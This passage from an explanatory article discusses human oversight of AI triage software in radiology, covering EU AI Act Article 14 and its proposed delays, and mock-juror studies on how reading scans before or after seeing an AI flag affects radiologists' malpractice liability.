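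The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, which is true of most diagnostic software.

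Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to read a scan in full. A product could probably comply with clear instructions, an override button and a warning about over-reliance, even though general warnings have had little effect in several experiments. As passed, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the requirements would not apply directly. Makers of triage software may therefore not have to comply with Article 14 for some time, if ever.

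### What jurors punish

In the US, malpractice law may influence radiologists more than device rules do. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge a missed brain bleed. Their paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the head CT as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

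Half of the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result. The others learned that the radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 (75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. The true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

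The radiologist made the same error in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. Participants may have thought two readings showed more care, or they may have been more forgiving of someone who formed an honest opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who committed to an answer first was also the one who looked twice. A real jury would also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case.

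In the opposite situation, the AI is wrong and the radiologist agrees with it because they over-rely on the missing flag. AJMC (2026) notes in its report on the experiment that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist in that case. An earlier study by the same group comes closer to testing this. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the study had more than 1,300 participants and included versions in which the AI found the abnormality, versions in which the AI also missed it, and versions with no AI. Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality than when both had missed it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that participants judged the radiologist who had contradicted the AI less harshly if they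 knew how often the AI was wrong.

If real juries behave this way, a radiologist has a strong legal reason to accept flags and a weaker one to search unflagged scans. In the thousand-scan example, a radiologist who accepted every flag would never overrule a correct one, but would report disease in 90 patients who don't have it. Missing one of the ten false negatives would look more excusable, since the software had missed it too. The fear of lawsuits therefore protects a patient with an unflagged bleed less than it protects one whose scan was flagged.

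Hospitals have a reason to make radiologists record an answer before they see the AI's. In an interview with AJMC, Bernstein describes this as a trade-off between reading time and liability that each practice must decide for itself. It could also help patients if radiologists do the first reading properly. But a time stamp shows only that a first reading took place, and a hurried radiologist could click "no bleeding" after a few seconds and have much the same record to show a jury. Neither experiment included a scan that no radiologist had read, so it's unclear whether jurors in that case would blame the hospital, the software's maker or nobody.
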